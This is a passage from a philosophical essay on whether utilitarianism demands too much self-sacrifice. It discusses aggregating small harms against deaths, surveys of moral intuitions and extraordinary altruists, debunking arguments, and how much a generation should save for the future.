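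Suppose David has 40 good years ahead of him, or 14,610 days, and a headache takes away a tenth of a good day. L/h is then 146,100. David owns medicine that he needs to live. A pharmacist could instead make it into headache tablets, or into smaller doses that would save five strangers who each have 40 good years ahead of them.

| What the medicine does if David gives it up | B (good days) | C (good days) | B − C |
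|---|---|---|---|
| Spares 100,000 headaches | 10,000 | 14,610 | −4,610 |
| Spares 150,000 headaches | 15,000 | 14,610 | 390 |
| Spares 730,500 headaches | 73,050 | 14,610 | 58,440 |
| Saves five lives | 73,050 | 14,610 | 58,440 |

If David's only choices are to keep the medicine or let 150,000 people have the tablets, act utilitarianism requires him to die for a net gain of about one good year. If a headache took away only a thousandth of a good day, the number of people needed would rise to about 14.6 million, but some number would be enough as long as each headache caused any loss at all. In ordinary life, nobody has to die to cure other people's headaches, so the example is only a test of the theory.

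The third and fourth rows have the same figures, yet most people find the third much harder to accept. Many people would call David a hero if he gave his medicine to the five strangers, but most would think it a terrible waste if he gave it up to cure headaches, even 730,500 of them. Each of the five strangers would lose as much as David would, while nobody with a headache would lose anything close to a life.

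A prerogative doesn't remove the difficulty. Scheffler's rule lets David keep the medicine until it would spare more than 1,461,000 headaches if M is 10, or about 219 million if M is 1,500, which is less than the population of the United States. People who object to the third row don't think that David should die at some higher number. They would also object if a hospital owned the medicine and let him die, even though the hospital would sacrifice nothing of its own. They therefore reject premise 2 itself, not only the demand it makes on David.

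### Taurek on whether numbers count

Taurek (1977) introduced the case of David and the five strangers in *Should the Numbers Count?* and argued that David may keep his drug even if giving it up would save all five. Taurek imagined one of the strangers admitting to David that his own life would probably contain no more happiness than David's, but pointing out that five lives together would contain far more. Taurek found this reasoning comical and outrageous. David could answer the claim that five deaths would be worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and the strangers' deaths would be worse for each of them. Taurek argued that none of the strangers has a claim on the drug, so the five together have none either, and David wrongs no one by keeping what is his.

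Taurek then argued that if David may use the drug to save himself, someone else who owned it and cared about David may use it to save him. He concluded that nobody has a duty to save the five unless they have a special obligation, such as a contract. If he owned the drug and all six were strangers to him, he might toss a coin to give each person an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

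Taurek's reason was that a loss matters because of what it means to the person who suffers it. He would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth more to him. But when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. In the same way, many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". He thought it would be contemptible for a crowd to ask a stranger to suffer severe pain so that each of them could avoid a lesser pain.

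Parfit (1978) accepted in *Innumerate Ethics* that David might be free to save himself but denied that this freedom extends to anyone else. Most people believe that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but that a bystander who would lose nothing ought to save the stranger. The man's permission is to protect *his own* arm, so it doesn't apply to the bystander. Taurek accepted that the bystander may save the arm, and Parfit knew of nobody else who held such a view.

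Parfit also defended adding up different people's pains. Someone might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in total. If fifty people each had one of those headaches, the total suffering would be about the same. If pains could be added only when one person feels them all, we might as well say they can be added only when they are felt at one moment, and then a long agony would be no worse than a short one.

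Parfit's first reply seems decisive against the coin toss. It still allows David to keep his drug, but for the ordinary reason that people may refuse very large sacrifices. His second reply shows that it makes sense to add up suffering, though a critic can still deny that the total determines who should bear a loss. Taurek's view also has an awkward consequence. If five deaths are no worse than one, the comrades of Urmson's soldier can be grateful to him, but they can't say that his sacrifice led to a better outcome.

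### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example concerns severe pain rather than death. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and the only way to spare him an hour of severe pain is to cancel part of a football broadcast that a great many people are enjoying. It seems clear that the station should help Jones, however many people are watching. Scanlon's contractualism supports this judgment because no single viewer's objection to missing part of the game is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to being left in pain.

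*The Separateness of Persons Objection* sets out Parfit's alternative explanation. Perhaps Jones comes first because he is much worse off than the viewers, and benefits to the worse off matter more. The two explanations lead to different conclusions when the smaller benefits go to people who are badly off. Giving five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer is clearly better than giving fifty more years to one adult, although no child gains as much as the adult would. Parfit concluded that small benefits do add up, and that benefits count for more when they go to those who have least.

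Unless the extra weight is infinite, some number of viewers will still outweigh Jones. Defenders of full aggregation (adding up benefits of every size) say that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, because people react in much the same way to a million and to a billion. This is a fair point about billions of people, but the judgement that David needn't die to cure headaches is just as firm when 150,000 people have them, enough to fill two large stadiums.

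### Voorhoeve's relevant claims

Many people are inclined to think that the number of people affected matters when the losses at stake are fairly close in size, but not when they are very far apart. This view is called partial aggregation. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gave it a precise form as a principle for distributing public resources for health, which he called Aggregate Relevant Claims. He restated and defended the principle in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015).

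1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

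A health service that followed this rule would save one young adult from fatal appendicitis rather than spare any number of people a day's headache, but it would let him die to prevent enough cases of paraplegia.

Step 4 needs a test for which claims are relevant, and Voorhoeve based his on what a person may refuse to give up to save a stranger. Suppose a woman about to lose the use of her legs can either prevent this or save a stranger's life, and she cares about herself as much as morality permits and about strangers only as much as it requires. She may save her legs, though saving the stranger would be admirable. Because she could reasonably put her own claim first, it also counts against a life when someone else must choose whom to help. Letting a stranger die to avoid a headache would be wrong, so a headache doesn't count against a life.

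Voorhoeve's test depends on the dispute about self-sacrifice, because it assumes that people may sometimes put their own smaller losses first. An act utilitarian thinks a person may put her own loss first only if it is at least as great as the stranger's. If she used the test, only claims as strong as a claim to life could count against a life, and no number of cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death. If people do have prerogatives, the size of those prerogatives determines which losses count. Voorhoeve doesn't use a multiplier, but suppose, as Scheffler does, that a person may give her own losses up to M times the weight of a stranger's. If M is 10, she may refuse to lose four good years to save David, so losses of that size or more count against his life. If M is 1,500, which lets Ruth live on $40,000, the threshold falls to about ten good days, and headaches would count if M reached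 146,100. More generous prerogatives therefore allow smaller losses to outweigh a life.

The rule also implies that a hospital that owned the drug should give it to the five strangers, while David may keep it if he owns it, because he may put his own life first. Neither he nor the hospital should turn it into headache tablets.

Some evidence suggests that people think this way. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% gave Voorhoeve's answers about paraplegia and headaches. Another 31% would save the one life in both cases, and only 4% gave the utilitarian answers. Voorhoeve thought the survey probably over-represented people interested in the question. But Voorhoeve and Luptakova (2021), in *How Do People Balance Death Against Lesser Burdens?*, found that an overwhelming majority of a representative British sample of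 389 held views at odds with the standard principles of health planning, which add up burdens of every size. In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis, which outraged the public.

John Halstead objected that Voorhoeve had built the rule to fit the verdicts he wanted. Voorhoeve replied that principles and judgements about cases can support each other, and that the rule draws on a distinction people already make between sacrifices they may refuse to make and those they may not. Mann (2026) starts from Voorhoeve's account and defends a view of this kind against its critics.

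### Norcross's chain

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Norcross argued that consequentialists must accept that enough small harms can together outweigh a death.

1. One death is less bad than a million broken legs.
2. A million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches.
3. So one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches.

Someone who thinks the second step is too abrupt can add more steps. Norcross's longer chain goes from deaths to mutilations, broken ankles, sprained ankles, and finally headaches, with more people harmed at each step. To reject the conclusion, a consequentialist might say that one of these harms is worse than any number of the next one down. Death is the most likely candidate, but Norcross asked whether anyone could believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

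The other way out is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Norcross imagined a trolley driver with three buttons. One leads to one death, another to a million broken legs, and the third to ten billion headaches. If the driver does nothing, all three happen. If each result is better than one of the others and worse than the other, then whichever button he presses, he should have pressed a different one.

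Voorhoeve's rule produces a similar circle. Suppose that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but lost fingers don't count against a death. An official who can prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers should prevent the lost fingers. If she then finds that she could save a dying man instead, she should switch to preventing the paraplegia, even though this doesn't save him.

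Voorhoeve defended this by comparing it with an optional sacrifice. You may keep your privacy rather than house an asylum seeker for several months. If an old friend asks to stay and you had promised him the room, you may not refuse him merely to keep your privacy, but you may give the room to the asylum seeker instead. The friend's request changes what you may do even though you turn it down, which shows that an option nobody takes can matter. It is less clear what the dying man gains when the official passes him over for paraplegics rather than for people losing fingers. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the circle fails.

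### Deaths for convenience

Norcross also argued that most people already accept deaths in exchange for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives a year. Most people gain only convenience from the higher limits, yet few think the country has a duty to lower them.

He considered several differences between this case and the headaches. Nobody knows in advance who will die on the roads, but a law to execute two people picked at random would be no better than a law to execute Fred and Barney. Drivers accept the risk, but some of the victims are children, and others die from the extra pollution without going near a car. Raising a speed limit lets people die rather than killing them, but Norcross thought this difference could save the ordinary view only if it were worse to kill one person than to let everyone die. The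 distinction also doesn't apply to David, since nobody proposes to kill him.

The most important difference seems to be risk. On the earlier figures, a 1 in 146,100 chance of losing his remaining 40 years is exactly as bad for David as a headache, so he would be sensible to run a smaller risk to avoid one. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, also uses risk to argue that one death is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for a day. One death is better than all five million running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill about five of them, and running that risk is better than all of them having the headache.

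A critic can accept that each of the five million would be wise to take the risk for her own sake, and still object that David would face certain death for the sake of others. This is the kind of case in which the separateness of persons is supposed to matter. But the critic then has to say how small a risk must be before headaches can outweigh it.

### Horton's arguments from combined choices and risk

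Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) raises this difficulty for partial aggregation, arguing that every version of the view faces a dilemma when we combine groups of people.

Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, explains the dilemma with hospital wards. The hospital would treat five people about to lose a limb rather than one dying man. It would also treat a thousand people about to lose a finger rather than a hundred about to become paraplegic. Now suppose the dying man shares a ward with the hundred facing paraplegia, and the people losing limbs share one with the people losing fingers.

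If the hospital treats the limbs and fingers, its choice looks absurd for a different reason. It would have saved the dying man over the fingers alone, yet it lets him die when a hundred paraplegics are added to his side and only five people losing limbs are added to the other. If it treats the dying man and the paraplegics, then merely because they share a ward, it chooses two groups that lost when considered separately.

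Hart rejects the first result and accepts the second. Two players can each be better than their counterparts and still make a worse team, so a combination needn't keep the ranking of its parts. When the wards merge, he would weigh people losing limbs against the paraplegics, whose loss is closer to theirs. That leaves nobody who can outweigh the dying man. Horton had objected that on such a view the right choice could depend on whether a rescuer's arms were long enough to press two buttons at once. Hart replied that two choices form one decision only if making one limits the other.

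This answers the objection about the buttons, but separate choices can go badly too. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* uses Horton's figures, on which 20 arms outweigh a life, 20 fingers outweigh an arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer must make three choices on different days, each concerning different people.

| Day | She can save | Or she can save | Partial aggregation requires |
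|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening she has saved 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had done the opposite every day, she would have saved 2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers. A full aggregationist avoids the smaller total by saving the 3,200 fingers on Wednesday, and so has to let someone die to save them.

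Horton (2020) made a similar argument about risk in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*. Most people would cure a stranger's headache even if it brought a minute chance of killing someone else, much as they would drive to a shop for aspirin. Suppose someone walks down a corridor with an enormous number of buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in the same lottery, whose winner dies. Pressing any single button seems as harmless as driving to get the aspirin. But pressing them all cures an enormous number of headaches and makes one death certain, which partial aggregation forbids.

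Parfit showed that refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a community of just over a million people can give one member an extra year of life or give each of the others an extra minute, and it faces this choice once for every member. Everyone gains one year if the community always chooses the year, but nearly two years if it always chooses the minutes.

Wu replies that Horton's argument depends on the assumption that a series of choices is permissible whenever each choice in it is. This assumption also causes trouble for limits on self-sacrifice. Suppose someone could spare a hundred people an hour of great pain each by suffering for one more second. It seems that she must, however long she has already suffered. But most people think she may refuse to suffer for decades, one second after another, even to spare a great many people an hour each. Anyone who thinks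 that Ruth may stop giving at some point, although each further pound does far more good than it costs her, must also deny that a series of duties always adds up to a duty to complete the series. This makes partial aggregation no stranger than ordinary beliefs about sacrifice. An act utilitarian can instead reject both partial aggregation and limits on self-sacrifice.

### What each side has to accept

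Act utilitarians have to accept that David should die to cure 150,000 headaches, and that a hospital should let him. Partial aggregationists have to accept that a rescuer can choose correctly three days in a row and still save only half of what she could have. Taurek avoids both results, but he has to accept tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or fifty.

The act utilitarian's bad result arises only in very rare cases, while a hospital might face something like the rescuer's week quite often. Still, the judgement that David needn't die to spare other people headaches is firmer than any principle about how a series of choices should add up, so no one has to abandon it because of Horton's arguments.

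The dispute changes very little for Ruth, because the case for giving to save children's lives doesn't depend on adding up trivial gains. Even if no number of headaches outweighs a life, a critic would still need another reason to think that Ruth may keep her money.

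## What people judge about sacrifice, and whether their judgements are evidence

A reductio of utilitarianism relies on judgements like the one that David may keep his medicine. Philosophers who use such judgements have usually assumed that nearly all their readers will agree with them. Researchers have since put such cases to several thousand people, whose answers are more divided than those philosophers assumed.

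### Legs, kidneys and spare money

For years psychologists measured how utilitarian people were by asking whether they would kill one person to save five. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argued that ordinary people's answers to these questions reflect commonsense moral notions and reveal little about utilitarian thinking. Several studies had found that people most willing to kill the one tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy, which would be odd if their answers showed concern for everyone's welfare.

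Kahane, Everett and colleagues therefore built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017) to separate two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is the belief that one should help everyone equally, even at great cost to oneself. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm innocent people when this does more good overall. They collected 94 statements and asked eleven moral philosophers, including Singer, Kagan and Norcross, how well each one distinguished utilitarians from other people. They then used the answers of 960 online participants to reduce the list to nine. Researchers have since given these nine statements to AI models as well.

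Five of the nine statements measure impartial beneficence. Three of these are that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency, that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed, and that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could help others a great deal. The other two are that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and that failing to help is as wrong as doing harm. The remaining four statements concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to find a bomb.

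People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neither agree nor disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives average scores from Kahane and colleagues' first two samples and from a German version that Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025) tested in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*.

| Sample | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
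| 960 online participants | 3.75 | 3.37 |
| 282 online participants | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| 378 people in Germany, 2019 | 4.33 | 3.19 |

In the two online samples, 39% and 35% scored above the midpoint for impartial beneficence, but only 16% of each clearly accepted this half of utilitarianism, with an average of 5 or more. Still, the reductio works only if people find the demand absurd, and an average just below "neither agree nor disagree" is far from calling it absurd. The German average is slightly above the midpoint, though Ambrasė and colleagues recruited mostly young people through a university and its town.

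These averages also combine different questions. Someone could agree that we should care equally about everyone and still think it outrageous to require a person to give up a leg. Other researchers have proposed splitting the five statements so that self-sacrifice is measured separately. In the German answers, responses to the leg and kidney statements were more closely correlated than the scale's original design allows. Ambrasė and colleagues nevertheless advise against the split, because utilitarians are committed to all five statements. That is a good reason to keep them together in a measure of utilitarianism, but a separate score for self-sacrifice would test the reductio better.

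Kahane and colleagues also found that the two attitudes are only weakly related. The correlation between them was 0.04 in the larger sample and 0.14 in the smaller, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. So most people who think they owe strangers a great deal are no more willing than others to harm an innocent person for the greater good. But among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy, the correlation was 0.75. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence also said they would give more of an imaginary $100 bonus to a charity for poor countries, while scores for instrumental harm were unrelated to the amount.

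### Sacrificing oneself instead of a stranger

Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser (2011) gave people the same three choices that Thomson gave her bystander. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015) report in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* that 48% said they would turn the trolley onto another person and 33% onto themselves. Thomson thought the bystander may not turn it onto another person and does not have to sacrifice their own life.

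Sachdeva and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, 122 students in India and the United States rated their approval, from 1 to 6, of actions that saved several people but killed one. When the death was a side effect of redirecting the danger, they approved about equally whether the agent died (3.87) or someone else did (3.98). When the rescue used a person's body to stop the danger, they approved more of the agent sacrificing himself (3.78) than of him sacrificing someone else (3.31).

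The second study asked 364 students in Iran and 58 in the United States about a wider range of situations, using a scale from −3 to 3. Average approval was 0.82 for sacrificing oneself, −0.14 for sacrificing a stranger and −0.67 for sacrificing a close relative. Losing a child or a parent would also be a terrible loss to the agent, so people were not simply approving of whichever sacrifice hurt the agent most. They seem to have thought that an agent is freer to give up his own life than anyone else's, which is close to the self-other asymmetry Slote and Sider described.

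In the third study, 186 online participants again preferred self-sacrifice, by 4.44 to 3.47 on the six-point scale, but only when the case put them in the agent's place. They showed no clear preference when the case described what someone else did.

None of these studies tested whether people thought the sacrifice was required. Urmson could accept all the figures, since he thought his soldier did something magnificent that nobody could have demanded. An act utilitarian would find them harder to accept as a guide to what is right, because the same number of people live and die whichever person the agent sacrifices. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that people would praise a soldier who covered a grenade to save five comrades, but would think it an aberration if a healthy soldier gave up all his organs to save the others, even though the benefits and harms could be the same in both cases. They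 also warn that people may act differently in real emergencies than they say they would in imaginary ones.

### Whether the demands seem unreasonable

Two philosophical experiments directly tested the reductio's premise. In *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, Bruder and Tanyi (2014) noted that the objection depends on the empirical claim that people find consequentialist demands unreasonable. They thought this intuition would be good evidence only if a strong majority shared it, and pointed out that other research on moral intuitions has often found about 90% agreement.

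Bruder and Tanyi's first experiment was an online survey with four scenarios. In one, a newly qualified civil engineer is invited to build an orphanage in an African country. Nobody else has applied, and without him the children will have no shelter. A friend then offers him a job at home. Depending on the version, the job is ordinary, his dream job, very lucrative, or both lucrative and his dream job. The better the offer, the more he gives up by going to Africa. The second experiment was a game adapted from behavioural economics. On average, people found the more extreme demands less reasonable. But even when the demands were highest, too few people disagreed with consequentialism for them to call the intuition that it demands too much widely shared.

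The participants in that project were students, so Tanyi and Bruder repeated the survey in *Consequentialism and Its Demands* (2014) with a sample that matched the German population in gender, age and education. They used eight scenarios, each in four versions. In the most demanding versions, a passer-by could give his favourite jacket, which cost €180, to a freezing homeless person. An heir could spend her whole inheritance on medicine for deadly diseases in Africa instead of the journey she had long dreamed of. A lawyer could lose a well-paid job that she found very meaningful by defending a tribal group who would otherwise lose their land. Participants said what they would do and then answered the question "Overall, what is the thing to do?"

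The results again gave Tanyi and Bruder some reason to doubt that most people have the intuition. They report in their abstract that this was true at every level of education, although people with less formal education were more likely to have the intuition.

These studies undermine the assumption that everybody intuitively rejects consequentialist demands. But a person can think that giving the jacket away is the thing to do without thinking it wrong to keep it, and the demandingness objection is about what would be wrong. The scenarios also describe single, moderate sacrifices. Participants did not have to judge whether Ruth, the accountant, must live on $20,000 for the rest of her career, or whether Urmson's soldier must die. Many people may well accept that the heir should give up her journey and still reject the further sacrifices act utilitarianism would require of her the following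 year.

Agreement among many people seems to make a judgement much better evidence only if they reached it independently. If they all learned it from the same parents, schools and newspapers, the ninetieth person's agreement adds very little to the first person's.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Some people do donate a kidney, as Joe could to save Sally's life. In 2021, 473 people in the United States received a kidney from a living donor who didn't know them, while 4,905 patients died waiting for one. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) reports these figures and compares 61 such donors with 58 other people of similar age, sex and education.

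The donors scored higher than the other participants on the Oxford scale's measure of impartial beneficence. Each extra point went with 65% higher odds that a participant was a donor. Scores for instrumental harm made no difference to those odds. The donors therefore resemble utilitarians in what they ask of themselves, but are no more willing than the other participants to impose a sacrifice on others.

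Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, measured how much less people care about others as they become more distant. They asked participants to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, with their best friend or nearest relative at number 1 and someone whose name they might not know at number 100. For seven places on the list, participants then made nine choices between keeping a sum of money and giving it up for the person there. The amount people will forgo usually follows a curve,

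v = V₀ / (1 + k × N),

where N is the person's place on the list, V₀ is the undiscounted value of the money and k is how steeply the person discounts. For someone who treated everybody on the list alike, k would be 0.

The researchers compared 217 people who had done something rare and costly for others with 58 controls. After adjusting for age and sex, those who had given a kidney to a stranger had a k about a quarter of the controls'. If V₀ is $85 and a control's k is 0.05, she would give up about $81 for the person at number 1 and $14 for the person at number 100. A donor with a quarter of that k would give up about $84 and $38. The two are almost equally generous to their best friends and differ mainly in their generosity to more distant people.

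Most people show some discounting of this kind. *Social discounting of pain* found it for other people's pain as well as for money, although some participants cared more about avoiding pain for someone very close to them than for themselves. Rhoads and colleagues found that aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone they knew discounted less than usual, but they found no reliable difference for bone marrow donors or people who had won medals for heroic rescues. The result for medal winners may be due to chance, because the group was small. If it isn't, Urmson's soldier may not have needed any unusual concern for strangers.

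*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger with 119 effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money) and 176 other adults. The donors and the effective altruists both scored higher than the other adults on impartial beneficence, with the effective altruists scoring highest. Only the effective altruists were more accepting of instrumental harm than the other adults. The donors did not fit the picture of a person who loves humanity and neglects her friends. They valued group loyalty more than the other adults did on one questionnaire, though they gave it less weight on another.

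A utilitarian might say that these donors see Sally's need clearly while the rest of us discount it. A critic might say that they care more about strangers, so giving a kidney is less of a sacrifice for them and tells us nothing about what Joe must do. The studies don't show which explanation is right. They measured donors only after the operation, and some may have come to believe in helping strangers partly because they had donated. The donors do show that people can make this sacrifice willingly, which weakens the objection that utilitarianism asks for more than human beings can give. But most critics claim only that Joe is morally allowed to refuse, even if he could bring himself to donate.

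### Self-interest, evolution and habit

Utilitarians who accept that morality demands self-sacrifice have to explain why so many people reject this claim. One way is to give a debunking argument, that is, to argue that people would reject the claim whether or not it was true. A judgement is not evidence if its source has nothing to do with the truth.

The simplest explanation appeals to self-interest. People with money to spare decide that nobody has to give it away, and they would think so whatever morality required. This is hard to dismiss as an account of Ruth's view of her own savings. It also fits the evidence that people will praise a sacrifice more readily than they will call it a duty, since they give up nothing by praising it.

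It explains the kidney case less well. On the invented figures given earlier, the average person would gain far more than she would lose from a duty to give a kidney, so anyone thinking only of her own prospects should welcome the duty. Yet most people think Joe may refuse.

The second argument appeals to evolution. Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered trolley cases, and found that thinking about pushing a man off a footbridge engaged areas associated with emotion more than thinking about flipping a switch did. Greene concluded that this explains why people object to the push and accept the switch, though the same number die. Singer drew the wider lesson that we should try to separate the judgements we owe to our evolutionary and cultural history from those with a better basis. Human ancestors who cared most about themselves and their kin left more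 descendants, which would explain why people give strangers much less weight even if strangers matter just as much. Matthew Braddock also argued, in *Defusing the Demandingness Objection* (2013), that the intuitions behind that objection are unreliable.

Greene's scans are weaker evidence here than they may look, because they compared responses to two ways of killing someone, while the demandingness objection is mostly about refusing to help. Kahane and colleagues found that people's attitudes to harming and to helping are nearly unrelated, so we can't assume that an explanation of one also explains the other. Singer's argument doesn't depend on the scans, but it does require that evolved selfishness be the *only* good explanation of why people think Joe may refuse, and a critic will say they think this because the kidney is his.

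The third argument is that these judgements may come from habit. Norcross says that utilitarians can accept that morality is very demanding, and asks why it should matter if this goes against common sense. Until fairly recently it was common sense that women ranked below men and some races below others, and even Aristotle and Hume agreed. Norcross claims only that a view should not be rejected merely because it conflicts with common sense, which is surely right.

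The comparison does less to show that common sense is wrong about sacrifice. People who believed women were inferior gave up that belief partly because it conflicted with their other commonsense beliefs, for instance that people with the same abilities deserve the same chances. Critics of utilitarianism reason in the same way when they use the judgement about Joe as evidence against the principle that requires him to give up his kidney.

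Judgements about sacrifice also seem to change with circumstances. Ambrasė and colleagues expected the pandemic to make Germans more utilitarian, because governments kept asking people to accept restrictions for others' sake. But when 348 people answered the scale in late 2022 and early 2023, agreement with impartial beneficence was lower than in 2019. Most of them had not taken part in 2019, and the answers of 39 people who responded more than once stayed fairly stable, so the fall doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. Still, if a few hard years can shift the average, it is difficult to treat it as a measure of moral truth.

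### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. They start with general principles and judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever they are less sure of until the two fit together. Bruder and Tanyi, in *How to Gauge Moral Intuitions?*, compare intuitions to observations in science. A theory should try to accommodate them, though there can be good reasons to discount some. On this approach, a debunking argument is a reason to give a judgement less weight, but the judgement may still count for something.

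Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, asks how much intuitions should count. He points out that a critic can turn Sobel's complaint about the demandingness objection around. The critic could say that the difference between losses a theory requires and losses it allows is obvious and needs no defence, and that by asking for one, Sobel has assumed that an intuition counts for little until somebody justifies it.

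Kagan and Hooker both use reflective equilibrium, but they disagree about whether a moral conviction needs further support to count as evidence. Kagan rejects "dangling distinctions", which are moral distinctions that nothing further explains. Hooker thinks some convictions are credible before any theory supports them, and that moral argument would have no starting point without them. Both agree that explanations have to stop somewhere, so neither can object merely that the other leaves something unexplained.

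Tedesco thinks neuroscience breaks the tie in Kagan's favour. If our intuitions may be little more than a residue of evolution, we should examine them before relying on them, and the critic must defend the distinction between required and allowed losses. Singer went further and questioned reflective equilibrium itself, arguing that a method that starts from bad data will give bad results. He granted that the method could be broadened to include every ground for distrusting an intuition, but worried that it would then have almost no content. Tedesco thinks a cautious version of the method is enough, so we need not abandon it.

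His modest view seems right to me, though the brain scans add little to it. One can ask a critic to explain a distinction simply because so much depends on it, but her intuition still counts for something before she finds an explanation. We can be more confident that Harriet Tubman did no wrong by not making one more journey than we can be in any explanation of why.

Debunking arguments also threaten judgements that utilitarians rely on. Singer's case for giving to distant strangers begins with a child drowning in front of a passer-by, which is as vivid and emotional a case as the man on the footbridge. The judgement that pain is bad also has an evolutionary explanation, since animals that didn't mind pain would not have lived long. If an evolutionary origin discredits the judgement that Joe may refuse, it also discredits the judgement that pain is bad, which utilitarians need.

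Utilitarians can reply that evolution would not favour impartial concern for strangers, so this concern probably comes from reasoning. The evidence from ordinary people gives this little support. Kahane and colleagues found that impartial beneficence correlated with sympathy for others (0.33) and, more weakly, with religious belief. It had no clear relation to education, to enjoyment of hard thinking or, among the philosophers, to years spent in the subject. But people who enjoy hard thinking are not necessarily good at it, and a belief that grows out of sympathy may still be true. If so, the critic's beliefs may also be true even if they did not come from reasoning.

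Debunking therefore has to proceed case by case. Self-interest easily explains a rich person's certainty that she may keep all her money, which is a good reason to distrust it. Debunking is weaker against the judgement that David may keep his medicine. Most people who consider his case share that judgement, though almost any of them is far more likely to have a headache than to be the one person who needs the medicine to live.

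## Sacrifice for future people, digital minds and beings who gain more

The children Ruth, the accountant, could save are alive now. But premise 4 requires only that some sacrifice open to the agent would benefit others more than it harms her, and those others could include people born in a thousand years, or beings who get more from a dollar than any human can. Including them makes the theory far more demanding. Economists faced this problem before most philosophers did, when they asked how much of its income a generation should save.

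### How much a generation should save

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out an answer in 1928 and noted that it was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* sets out a simple version of the problem, in which all generations are the same size, everyone in a generation has the same income, and the aim is to maximize total welfare across generations. The answer depends on three numbers.

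- *r* is the yearly return on savings.
- *d* is the rate at which the total discounts future welfare. Here it stands for the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, so 0.1% means a chance of 1 in 1,000.
- *e* measures how fast extra income loses value. If a person's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when *e* is 1, a quarter as much when *e* is 2, and an eighth as much when *e* is 3.

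The earlier assumption that each halving of Ruth's spending lowers her welfare by the same amount means that *e* is 1. The best saving rate then follows in four steps.

1. A dollar saved today becomes 1 + *r* dollars next year. Those dollars count for less than today's, partly because of *d* and partly because people will be richer. If spending grows at a rate *g*, an extra dollar loses value at a rate of about *e* × *g* a year.
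2. It is worth saving more as long as *r* is greater than *d* + *e* × *g*. Under the best plan the two are equal, so *g* = (*r* − *d*) / *e*.
3. All income in the model is the return on past savings. If people save a share *s* of their income, their wealth grows by *s* × *r* a year, and so does their spending.
4. The two growth rates must match, so *s* × *r* = (*r* − *d*) / *e*, which gives

s = (r − d) / (e × r).

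The table uses a return of 4% and a *d* of 0.1%.

| *e* | Share of income saved | Left to spend from $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | $1,500 |
| 2 | 48.75% | $30,750 |
| 3 | 32.5% | $40,500 |

When *e* is 1, the people who start the plan live on a fortieth of their income. Compared with a country that saves 15%, they and their descendants would have less to spend each year for about 107 years. After 200 years their descendants would have more than twenty times as much to spend, and according to the theory, this gain outweighs a century of hardship for earlier generations.

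### Dasgupta and the Stern Review

The economist Partha Dasgupta used this result against the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. The Review recommended spending about 1% of the world's income each year on cutting emissions, and its central case set *d* at 0.1% and *e* at 1. In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), Dasgupta pointed out that these values imply a "patently absurd" saving rate of 97.5% of a country's income, when Britain was saving about 15%.

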